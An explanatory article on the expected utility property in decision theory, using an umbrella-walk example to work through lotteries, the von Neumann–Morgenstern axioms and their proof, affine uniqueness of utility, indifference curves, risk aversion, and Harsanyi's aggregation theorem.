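# The expected utility property: how the value of a lottery combines what an agent wants with what it believes

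## Outcomes, lotteries and utility numbers

An agent has the expected utility property if it values a gamble at the average of what the possible results are worth to it, weighted by their probabilities. The property belongs to decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind choices and how an agent's preferences, beliefs and desires fit together. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Economists have used the property mainly to model how people behave under risk, and philosophers have used it mainly as a standard of rational choice.

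One example can illustrate most of the definitions. A person about to take a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She would rather not carry it on a dry day, but she would much rather carry it than get soaked. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, but the numbers below are different.

### Outcomes and preferences

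The walk has three possible outcomes: she stays dry without carrying an umbrella, she stays dry but carries one, or she gets wet. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines outcomes more loosely as whatever the agent has preferences over. If the walker cared whether her shoes survived, "wet" would have to become two outcomes. She doesn't, so "wet" covers both a drizzle and a downpour.

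A preference relation compares outcomes two at a time. Decision theorists write x ⪰ y when the agent finds x at least as desirable as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ⪰ y holds and y ⪰ x does not; indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold. The relation is complete if it ranks every pair of outcomes (ties allowed), and transitive if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z always imply x ⪰ z. When a relation over finitely many outcomes is complete and transitive, we can rank the outcomes from worst to best and assign them numbers so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y. This assignment is called a utility function.

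Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but decision theorists today usually use it to mean only a measure of preference. A person who would rather give her money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has, in the modern sense, a higher utility for giving, whether or not giving makes her happier.

### Lotteries

The walker does not choose among outcomes directly. If she leaves the umbrella at home, the weather settles whether she ends up dry or wet. What she chooses is a lottery, that is, a probability distribution over outcomes. The usual notation lists each outcome behind its probability:

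L = [p₁: o₁, p₂: o₂, …, pₖ: oₖ]

The probabilities in a lottery cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella behind is the lottery [0.7: dry and unburdened, 0.3: wet]. Taking it is [1: dry but carrying], because she stays dry in any weather. A sure outcome is thus a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1, so a single preference relation can cover both certain and uncertain prospects.

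The prize of a lottery may itself be a lottery. Suppose the walker cannot make up her mind and tosses a fair coin, taking the umbrella on heads and leaving it on tails. She then faces a compound lottery:

[0.5: dry but carrying, 0.5: [0.7: dry and unburdened, 0.3: wet]]

To reduce it to a simple one, multiply the probabilities along each path. Heads leads to carrying with probability 0.5. Tails followed by dry weather has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and tails followed by rain has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The result is

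[0.5: dry but carrying, 0.35: dry and unburdened, 0.15: wet]

So far this is only the arithmetic of probability. Decision theorists also assume that the agent is indifferent between the compound lottery and its reduction. The textbook just mentioned lists this among its axioms under the nickname "no fun in gambling". The nickname points to a possible objection, since some people enjoy the suspense of a coin toss and others hate it. The textbook handles this by including any such taste in the outcomes. For a walker who dislikes suspense, "dry after a nervous toss" is a different outcome from "dry", so the two lotteries no longer have the same prizes. This solves the problem but makes the list of outcomes longer.

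### Averages of money and averages of utility

The expectation of a quantity over a lottery is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* takes its first example from Christiaan Huygens's 1657 treatise on games of chance. One player hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and a second player picks a hand. The expectation is ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5 shillings. Huygens took this to be what the game is worth to the second player, who will actually get either three or seven. For the next half-century, most mathematicians who studied games of chance agreed that the fair price of a gamble is its expected payoff.

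Daniel Bernoulli rejected this rule in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a Latin paper of 1738 that appeared in English in 1954. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be ill-advised not to buy it at that price. The same sum is worth different amounts to the two men, so Bernoulli proposed averaging the utilities of the possible gains instead of the gains themselves. He called the result the "mean utility".

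Bernoulli also guessed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility grow with the logarithm of wealth. The ticket is then worth √(100 × 20,100) − 100, or about 1,318 ducats, to a man who owns 100 ducats, and about 9,545 to a man who owns 100,000. At a price of 9,000, the first should sell it and the second should buy it. Bernoulli knew there were exceptions. For example, a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man would. Such exceptions count against the logarithm as a description of how people value money, but the rule of averaging utilities doesn't depend on it.

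### Rankings and intervals

Averaging utilities requires numbers that do more than rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance between two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance between two others with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only rank the outcomes, 10 would serve as well as 5, because the order stays the same. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better. Utilities that only rank outcomes are called ordinal, and their average has no meaning of its own. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Talc is 1 and topaz is 8, which means that topaz scratches talc but doesn't show how much harder it is.

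Averaging requires an interval scale, on which the sizes of the gaps between numbers also carry information. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that lotteries can supply one. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. If she were indifferent at a very small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would be hardly better than Amsterdam for her.

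The two end points are free choices. Someone who sets Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 must put Bangkok at 4, and the new numbers come from the old ones by u′ = 4u + 1. A change of this form, u′ = au + b with a positive, is a positive affine transformation. It alters the unit and the zero of the scale, much as the step from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, and it can never reverse a comparison between lotteries. The reason is a line of algebra. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

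Σ pᵢ(a·u(oᵢ) + b) = a·Σ pᵢu(oᵢ) + b

so every lottery's average goes through the same conversion as the outcomes, and the larger average stays the larger.

A utility of 0.75 has meaning only in relation to the utilities of other outcomes, and one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's. Two travellers may agree on the 3/4 even if one longs to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The method also assumes that the traveller values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, which a sceptic would question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this objection with conditions on preferences that imply the averaging.

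### The property and its two parts

The expected utility property can now be stated exactly. An agent has it if, for every lottery L,

U(L) = E[U(o)] = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₖU(oₖ)

where o is an outcome drawn from L. On the left stands the value of the lottery taken as a whole, as the agent ranks it against other lotteries and against sure outcomes. On the right stands an average that anyone could compute from the agent's utilities for the separate outcomes.

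Each term on the right multiplies a utility by a probability. The utility U(oᵢ) is evaluative and measures how good the outcome would be by the agent's own standards. The probability pᵢ is descriptive and measures only how likely the outcome is. A new weather forecast gives the walker no reason to mind getting soaked more or less than before, and a sore shoulder that makes her hate carrying things doesn't affect the chance of rain.

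The expected utility equation is Bernoulli's mean utility in modern notation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rebuilt it on preferences in their 1944 book (second edition 1947). More recently, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of large language models in *Utility Engineering*. They described the property as merging an agent's evaluative dimension, which they identified with the utility function, and its descriptive dimension, which they identified with the world model. A world model is the agent's picture of how things are and what is likely to lead to what.

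The idea behind this wording goes back to the 1970s, when, as Moscati recounts, David Lewis and other philosophers began to read the formula as a precise version of the common-sense view that people's decisions come from their desires and beliefs. On this reading, utility stands for desire and probability for belief. Moscati considers the reading debatable, because it is controversial whether the utility function captures desires and whether the multiplying and adding is as simple as the common-sense picture suggests. The merger wording also needs some care because von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries whose probabilities are given, as with a fair coin or a numbered ticket, so the agent need only accept them. The agent contributes the descriptive part herself when nobody states the odds and she has to judge them, as a walker does by looking at the sky.

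For the walk, let the utility of staying dry without the umbrella be 1, of staying dry but carrying it 0.8, and of getting wet 0. By the holiday method, the 0.8 means that she finds staying dry but carrying the umbrella for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of staying dry without it and a 0.2 chance of getting wet. Let the chance of rain be 0.3.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
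|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Taking the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she does better to take it. The coin toss from earlier, in its reduced form, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.75, which is halfway between the two acts because the coin gives each an even chance.

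If the forecast improves and the chance of rain falls to 0.1, leaving the umbrella scores 0.9 and taking it scores 0.8, so she should now leave it, although her tastes haven't changed. If the chance of rain stays at 0.3 but a sore shoulder lowers the utility of carrying the umbrella to 0.6, taking it scores 0.6 and leaving it scores 0.7, so she should also leave it. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same in each case, so the ranking alone doesn't determine her choice. In general, if r is the chance of rain and c is the utility of carrying the umbrella, she should take it when c is greater than 1 − r, or equivalently when c + r is greater than 1. A neighbour who sees her set out without it can infer that c + r is at most 1, but not whether she expects a dry day or hates carrying umbrellas.

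Knowing the total does not help the neighbour much more, because a change in belief and a change in desire can produce the same score. If the chance of rain falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the score of leaving the umbrella rises from 0.7 to 0.9. It also rises to 0.9 if the chance stays at 0.3 but she minds getting wet much less, so that the utility of getting wet rises from 0 to ⅔ (0.3 × ⅔ + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9).

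## The theorem that makes a lottery's utility an average

The walker's 0.8 for carrying the umbrella came from a single comparison with a gamble, on the assumption that she values lotteries at their average utility. *Preference*, a chapter on decision theory, describes this procedure as applying the expected utility rule backwards, from choices to utilities. It defends the procedure on the grounds that measuring anything we can't observe directly requires assuming some link between it and things we can observe. But it also notes that the procedure can fail, because an agent might rank an outcome between two others but find no lottery over those two exactly as good, in which case the method gives the outcome no utility.

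Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when the procedure succeeds. They stated conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, without referring to utilities or averages, and proved that any agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by their average utility.

### The four axioms

The notation pL + (1 − p)N means the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms apply to preferences between all lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome with certainty.

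| Axiom | Condition, for all lotteries L, M and N | A pattern it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ⪰ M or M ⪰ L | The walker can't rank getting wet against carrying the umbrella, and isn't indifferent between them either |
| Transitivity | If L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, then L ⪰ N | Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home |
| Continuity | If L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 | The walker would rather not carry the umbrella, but takes it whenever the chance of rain is above zero |
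| Independence | L ⪰ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ⪰ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p above 0 and up to 1 | The walker would take the umbrella, but decides to leave it on learning that a coin toss may cancel the walk |

*Preference* lists a fifth condition, that the agent is indifferent between a compound lottery and its reduction. This is the "no fun in gambling" assumption from earlier. If a lottery is defined as a probability distribution over outcomes, the condition holds by definition, because a compound lottery and its reduction are the same lottery.

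Completeness allows ties but requires an agent to compare every pair of lotteries. Denti (2015) points out in *Expected Utility*, a set of MIT teaching notes, that an agent may be unable to rank two very different alternatives. Robert Aumann developed a theory of such incomplete preferences in 1962. In a later version by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an average as M.

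Maurice comes from an exercise in *Preference*. He prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. Each preference makes sense alone, but together they form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers can represent them. Transitivity also applies to indifference, where it requires more than it seems to. Denti imagines a person who is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by no more than some tiny amount. If that amount is a cent, she is indifferent between nothing and one cent, between one cent and two, and so on, so transitivity makes her indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. Anyone with transitive preferences who prefers the billion to nothing therefore can't be indifferent to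 every one-cent difference.

The version of continuity in the table assumes that there is a point of indifference, while Denti derives that point from a more technical condition. One set contains the values of p for which pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as M, and another contains the values for which it is at most as good. Denti assumes that both sets are closed, meaning that each contains its boundary points. By completeness, every p from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of the sets. Neither is empty, since p = 1 belongs to the first and p = 0 to the second. An interval can't be divided into two closed, non-empty sets that don't overlap, so some p lies in both, and at that p the agent is indifferent.

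The theorem needs continuity. Suppose the walker always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of getting wet, and considers the chance of carrying the umbrella only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. But she prefers carrying the umbrella to any gamble that gives her a chance ε of getting wet and otherwise keeps her dry without it, however small ε is. If staying dry without the umbrella has utility 1 and getting wet has utility 0, the utility of carrying it must be greater than 1 − ε for every positive ε, and so at least 1. But it must also be less than 1, because she prefers staying dry without the umbrella, so no utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries can represent her preferences.

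The proof relies most on independence, and critics attack it more than the other axioms. The rationale for the axiom is that N is the same in both mixtures. If N comes up, it makes no difference whether the agent chose L or M, and if it doesn't, she faces the same choice between L and M as before. A coin toss that may cancel the walk therefore gives the walker no reason to change her mind about the umbrella. Independence still allows the value of a thing to depend on what comes with it. Someone may prefer coffee to tea without a biscuit and tea to coffee with one. This is compatible with the axiom because a lottery never delivers two of its outcomes together.

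The words "exactly when" also matter, because the theorem needs both halves of the axiom. Suppose an agent faces only two outcomes, dry and wet, and cares only whether she has some chance of staying dry. She is indifferent between a 1% chance of staying dry and certainty, and prefers either to being certain to get wet. Mixing never reverses her preferences, so she satisfies the half of the axiom that runs from L ⪰ M to the mixtures. But she can't have the expected utility property, because her indifference would require u(dry) = 0.01u(dry) + 0.99u(wet), which makes the two utilities equal, although she prefers dry. The other half of the axiom rules her out. Mixing dry equally with dry gives dry, and mixing wet equally with dry gives a 50% chance of dry. She is indifferent between these, so that half would require her to find wet at least as good as dry. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025)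 uses two separate conditions, that mixing preserves strict preference and that it preserves indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the axiom in the table.

### From the axioms to the average

The theorem concerns an agent with preferences between all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries L and M,

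L ⪰ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(oᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to the outcome oᵢ. Let U(L) be the sum Σ pᵢu(oᵢ). For a sure outcome o, U(o) is just u(o), so U(L) = E[U(o)], which is the expected utility property.

It is easy to get from the averages to the axioms. If an agent ranks lotteries by the number U(L), her preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. For independence, note that

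U(pL + (1 − p)N) = pU(L) + (1 − p)U(N)

When L and M are each mixed with N, the term (1 − p)U(N) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the comparison between U(L) and U(M). For continuity, suppose U(L) ≥ U(M) ≥ U(N). The agent is indifferent between M and the mixture of L and N when p = (U(M) − U(N)) / (U(L) − U(N)), which lies between 0 and 1. (If U(L) = U(N), all three lotteries tie and any p will do.) By the theorem, if no utility function represents an agent's preferences in this way, she must violate at least one axiom. Anyone who thinks a reasonable agent can lack the expected utility property therefore has to say which axiom a reasonable agent may break.

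The other direction is harder, because the utility function has to be constructed from the preferences. The proof below follows Denti's in outline, measuring every lottery by comparing it to gambles between the best and worst outcomes.

Completeness and transitivity let us rank the finitely many outcomes and pick a best one, b, and a worst one, w. For the walker, b is staying dry without the umbrella and w is getting wet. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, she is indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all lotteries, so any constant function works as u. Otherwise, b ≻ w. Let G(p) be the gamble [p: b, 1 − p: w].

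Next, we use independence to show that a higher chance of b always makes a better gamble. Since b ≻ w, mixing both with w gives G(p) ≻ w for any p above 0. If q is smaller than p, G(q) is a mixture that gives G(p) with probability q/p and w otherwise. For example, G(0.3) is an even chance of G(0.6) or w. If we replace w in this mixture with G(p), which is better, the whole mixture becomes G(p), so G(p) ≻ G(q) by independence.

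Every outcome x lies between b and w, so by continuity x ∼ G(p) for some p. This p is unique, because otherwise, by transitivity, the agent would be indifferent between two gambles with different chances of b. We define u(x) as this p. Then u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0, and the walker's utility for carrying the umbrella is 0.8.

Any lottery L = [p₁: x₁, …, pₖ: xₖ] gives x₁ with probability p₁ and otherwise some lottery R over the remaining outcomes. The agent is indifferent between x₁ and G(u(x₁)), so by independence she is also indifferent between L and the lottery we get by replacing x₁ with G(u(x₁)). We can then replace x₂ through xₖ in the same way, one at a time. By transitivity, she is indifferent between L and the final result, a compound lottery whose every prize is a gamble between b and w.

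Reducing it takes one line of arithmetic. The agent gets b by way of the i-th prize with probability pᵢu(xᵢ), so her total chance of b is the sum of these products. Therefore

L ∼ G(p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ))

On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is a probability. A gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability, and the worst outcome otherwise, is exactly as good as the lottery.

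For example, take an even chance of carrying the umbrella or getting wet. Carrying it is as good as G(0.8), so this lottery is as good as an even chance of G(0.8) or getting wet, which gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected utility formula gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. In the original problem, with a 0.3 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is already the gamble G(0.7), and taking it is as good as G(0.8). The walker should take it because G(0.8) offers a higher chance of the same prize.

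The last step of the proof compares any two lotteries L and M. L is as good as G(U(L)), and M is as good as G(U(M)). By transitivity, the agent ranks L and M as she ranks these two gambles, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance of b. So L ⪰ M exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M).

If the walker satisfies the axioms, the theorem lets us derive her ranking of the infinitely many lotteries over her three outcomes from the order of the outcomes and the single number 0.8. In general, n outcomes require n − 2 such numbers. The theorem also makes the axioms testable, since we can find the 0.8 from one comparison and then check whether it predicts her other choices.

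*Preference* uses two arbitrary outcomes as reference points, which need not be the best and worst, and extends the scale in either direction. Suppose the walker might also stay dry and run into an old friend, which she would like even better. If staying dry unburdened for certain is as good to her as an even chance of meeting the friend or getting wet, then 1 = ½u + ½ × 0, so meeting the friend has a utility of 2. She might also drop her phone in a puddle, which is worse than getting wet. If getting wet for certain is as good as a ¾ chance of staying dry unburdened and a ¼ chance of losing the phone, then 0 = ¾ × 1 + ¼u, so losing the phone has a utility of −3. The utilities of the original outcomes don't change.

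### Which changes of scale keep the choices

As with the holidays, the numbers for the best and worst outcomes are free choices. The second part of the theorem says that nothing else is free. Suppose that v is another function on the outcomes whose averages represent the same preferences. The agent is indifferent between each outcome x and the gamble G(u(x)), so v must give them the same value:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = (v(b) − v(w))u(x) + v(w)

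This has the form au(x) + b₀, where a = v(b) − v(w) and b₀ = v(w). The agent prefers b to w, so a is positive and v is a positive affine transformation of u. The earlier algebra showed that every such transformation preserves the ranking of lotteries, and this argument shows that no other change to the outcome utilities does.

For example, if staying dry unburdened has utility 10 and getting wet has utility −5, then carrying the umbrella must have utility 15 × 0.8 − 5 = 7. The ratio between two utilities has no meaning because it changes with the scale. The utility of carrying was 80% of the best outcome's on the old scale and is 70% on the new one. The ratio between differences in utility stays the same. On both scales, the difference between getting wet and carrying is four times as large as the difference between carrying and staying dry unburdened.

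Squaring the walker's utilities preserves only their order. The utility of carrying the umbrella falls from 0.8 to 0.64, while the other two outcomes stay at 1 and 0. With a 0.3 chance of rain, taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.64 and leaving it 0.7, so leaving it is the better choice. The squared utilities describe a different person, who minds carrying an umbrella more and would be indifferent between carrying it and a 0.64 chance of the best outcome. When the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.36, the walker takes the umbrella and this person leaves it. Below 0.2 both leave it, and above 0.36 both take it.

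Ordinalist economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order of preference. *Preference* points out that the recommended act would then often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent that order. The theorem shows that the choices of agents who satisfy the axioms reveal more than an order.

Squaring has a different effect if we apply it after averaging. Let V(L) = U(L)², with U scaled from 0 to 1. V ranks all lotteries in the same order as U. Taking the umbrella scores 0.64 and leaving it scores 0.49, so the walker still takes it. But V doesn't have the expected utility property. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.7 chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of one worth 0, so the probability-weighted average is 0.7, not 0.49. The theorem guarantees that some function with the property represents the agent's preferences, but many functions without it represent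 them too.

### Straight and parallel lines

With three outcomes, we can draw all the lotteries as points in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the walker's chance of getting wet, and the vertical axis shows her chance of staying dry without the umbrella. The remaining probability is her chance of carrying the umbrella. Taking the umbrella is the corner (0, 0), and the gambles between the best and worst outcomes lie along the opposite side, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Leaving the umbrella with a 0.3 chance of rain is the point (0.3, 0.7) on that side.

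If the point is (x, y), the lottery's expected utility is

y + 0.8(1 − x − y) = 0.8 − 0.8x + 0.2y

An indifference curve joins lotteries that are equally good for the agent. Here each one is a straight line on which y rises by 4 whenever x rises by 1. The walker will accept a one-point rise in the percentage chance of getting wet if the chance of staying dry unburdened rises by four points and the chance of carrying falls by five. The line through (0, 0) meets the sloping side at (0.2, 0.8), a gamble she finds as good as carrying the umbrella. Leaving the umbrella, at (0.3, 0.7), is on the worse side of this line. If the chance of rain falls to 0.1, leaving it moves to (0.1, 0.9), on the better side.

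Independence makes indifference curves straight. Suppose the agent is indifferent between L and M. Mixing each with M in the same proportion turns L into a mixture of L and M and leaves M unchanged. By independence, she is indifferent between these two results. The mixtures of L and M form the segment between them, so the whole segment lies on one indifference curve.

Independence also makes the indifference curves parallel. Mixing the same L and M with a third lottery N, in equal proportions for both, moves the two points the same fraction of the way toward N, so the segment between them gets shorter but keeps its direction. By independence, the agent is also indifferent between the new end points. For example, (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) lie on one of the walker's indifference curves, which has a slope of 4. Mixing each equally with getting wet gives (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), which lie on another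 line with a slope of 4. The first point is the even chance of carrying or getting wet, and the second is its equivalent, a 0.4 chance of the best outcome.

The slope of the lines is the utility gap between carrying and getting wet divided by the gap between staying dry unburdened and carrying, which is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A positive affine transformation multiplies both gaps by the same number, so the slope doesn't change. Squaring the utilities changes the slope to 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. The lines are still straight and parallel, so they still describe an agent with the expected utility property, but that agent makes different choices from the walker. If an agent's indifference curves bend or fan out, no assignment of utilities will fit them, and experiments on independence test for choices that imply such curves.

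### Mixture sets and machine-checked proofs

Israel Herstein and John Milnor generalised the theorem in 1953. The proof uses very little about probability distributions except that they can be mixed, so Herstein and Milnor replaced the set of lotteries with any set that has a suitable mixing operation. Mixing x and y with all the weight on x must give x. Swapping x and y must make no difference if their weights are swapped too. A two-stage mixture must reduce to a single mixture, as it does for lotteries, so an even mixture of y with an even mixture of x and y is the same as a quarter of x and three quarters of y. Herstein and Milnor also needed only a weak form of independence, namely that if x ∼ y, then an even mixture of x and z is as good as an even mixture of y and z.

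They proved that preferences on such a set are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy this weak independence if and only if some linear function U represents them. Linear means that U(αx + (1 − α)y) = αU(x) + (1 − α)U(y). Since a lottery is a mixture of its outcomes, its utility under U is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Such a set may have no best or worst alternative. Denti shows how to do without them under the ordinary independence axiom. The method is to build U between one pair of alternatives, fix its values at two points as 0 and 1, and then extend it to pairs that are increasingly far apart. Widening the range never changes the values already assigned, because the two fixed points determine the scale.

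Researchers have also checked the theorem with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a formal proof. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalises both directions in Isabelle/HOL for finitely many outcomes. In 2025 Li published a formalisation in Lean 4, another proof assistant, with proofs that the utility function exists and is unique up to positive affine transformation.

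The continuity axiom printed in Li's version is flawed. It applies whenever L ⪰ M ⪰ N and L ≻ N, and requires some mixture of L and N, with positive weight on both, to be strictly better than M. When M is L itself, this means that mixing L with something worse can improve it, which contradicts a result that Li derives from independence. So only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms, and for her the theorem is trivial. The flaw is easy to fix by applying the condition only when L ≻ M ≻ N and handling ties separately. Parsert and Kaliszyk avoid it by using the indifference form of continuity and allowing p to be 0 or 1. Someone still has to check that the axioms describe the intended agents, because a proof assistant can confirm only that the theorem follows from them.

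## When the property holds by construction and when it can fail

We set the walker's utility for carrying the umbrella at 0.8 because she was indifferent between carrying it and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome. The expected utility equation therefore has to hold for that gamble.

The property can fail for other lotteries. If the walker satisfies the axioms, she finds an even chance of carrying the umbrella or getting wet as good as a 0.4 chance of the best outcome. Suppose she instead finds it only as good as a 0.35 chance. The lottery then has a utility of 0.35, measured in the same way as the outcomes, but the average utility of its prizes is 0.4, so the equation fails. Her preferences also violate independence or transitivity, which together require the lottery's utility to be 0.4. When utilities are measured using gambles, the equation can fail only if a person's preferences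 violate an axiom.

The argument for expected utility in *Preference* also needs the premise that the function built from an agent's choices is her true utility function. The axioms don't imply this, so someone who thinks of utility as a feeling or a degree of well-being can accept every axiom and still reject the premise.

### Utility measured some other way

Suppose the walker rates her satisfaction with each outcome. She rates getting wet at 0, staying dry without the umbrella at 1, and carrying the umbrella at 0.6. She is still indifferent between carrying it and the gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome.

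| Scale | Carrying the umbrella | Average over the gamble's prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Felt satisfaction | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Utility from gambles | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Since she finds the two options equally good, the equation requires the two numbers in each row to be equal, but on the satisfaction scale they aren't. Using average satisfaction to predict her choice also gives the wrong answer. With a 0.3 chance of rain, her average satisfaction is 0.7 if she leaves the umbrella and 0.6 if she takes it, but she takes it.

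In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, including her cravings, moral commitments and sense of duty. So the claim that people maximise their expected pleasure is a separate one, which may be false, and the walker's satisfaction ratings aren't her utilities.

Her ratings don't show that she breaks an axiom either. We can rescale satisfaction with an increasing function φ that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and moves 0.6 to 0.8. If her preferences satisfy the axioms and her ratings rank the outcomes as she does, the averages of φ(satisfaction) fit her choices between all lotteries. If her preferences violate the axioms, no choice of φ makes the averages fit all her choices.

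How finely we describe the outcomes also affects whether the equation can fail. In an example from the notes, Emily is indifferent between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she declines. If her utility depends only on which mug and how much money she has, no utility function fits her choices. But if she also cares about not giving up things she owns, swapping has a different outcome from buying the blue mug at the start, and the conflict disappears. A test of the property must therefore fix the list of outcomes in advance, because otherwise any choice that conflicts with the property can be explained away by adding a new outcome.

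### Risk aversion and the curve of utility

The same ambiguity affects the best-known use of expected utility in economics. Suppose a person's utility for x pounds is √x, and she has an even chance of £0 or £100. The expected payoff is £50, but the expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, which is the utility of £25. She would therefore exchange the gamble for any sure sum above £25. Economists call £25 the gamble's certainty equivalent, and they call her risk-averse because £25 is less than the expected £50.

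She is risk-averse because her utility curve gets flatter as the sums get larger. Compared with a sure £50, winning adds about 2.9 units of utility and losing takes away about 7.1. If the curve were a straight line, the gain and the loss would be equal and she would be risk-neutral. If it got steeper, she would prefer the gamble.

The standard measure of this bending is −u″(x)/u′(x), the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. Dividing by the slope makes it independent of the unit of utility, since doubling u doubles both derivatives. For √x it is 1/(2x), so a person with this utility function minds a £10 risk less as she gets richer. Multiplying it by x gives relative risk aversion, which measures aversion to risking a fixed fraction of the total and is always ½ for √x. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) reports that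 empirical studies usually find that absolute risk aversion falls with the amount of money and relative risk aversion rises.

The curve can reflect diminishing satisfaction from each extra pound, as Bernoulli thought, but it can also reflect a dislike of uncertainty about how satisfied one will be. Suppose Anna and Ben both have the utility function √x. Anna's satisfaction from x pounds is √x, and she values a gamble at its average satisfaction. Ben's satisfaction is proportional to money, but he dislikes uncertainty about how satisfied he will be, so his choices follow the average of the square root of his satisfaction. Each values an even chance of £0 or £100 at £25, though £25 is half as satisfying as £100 for Anna and a quarter as satisfying for Ben. They make the same choice between any two money lotteries, so telling them apart would require evidence other than those choices.

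### What the numbers measure

In a 1954 article, *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*, Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two meanings of utility. The classic notion was the nineteenth-century economists' idea of an amount of satisfaction, and the current one came from von Neumann and Morgenstern. In *The Cardinal Which Is Ordinal* (1958), William Baumol promised to show that, in the older economists' sense, von Neumann and Morgenstern's index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure" (quoted by Econlib). According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, most economists came to agree that utilities from gambles are unique up to the choice of unit and zero point but don't measure goodness in the older sense.

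The distinction matters most when adding up different people's utilities. In 1955 John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best option has the greatest total well-being. In his aggregation theorem, every member of a society satisfies the axioms, and so does an observer who ranks lotteries on the society's behalf. If the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

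Amartya Sen objected that this sum needn't be a sum of well-being. For example, suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being, and the observer gives them equal weight. One policy gives them well-being of 25 and 0, and another gives them 9 each. A utilitarian chooses the first policy because it has more total well-being (25 rather than 18), but Harsanyi's observer chooses the second because it has more total utility (6 rather than 5).

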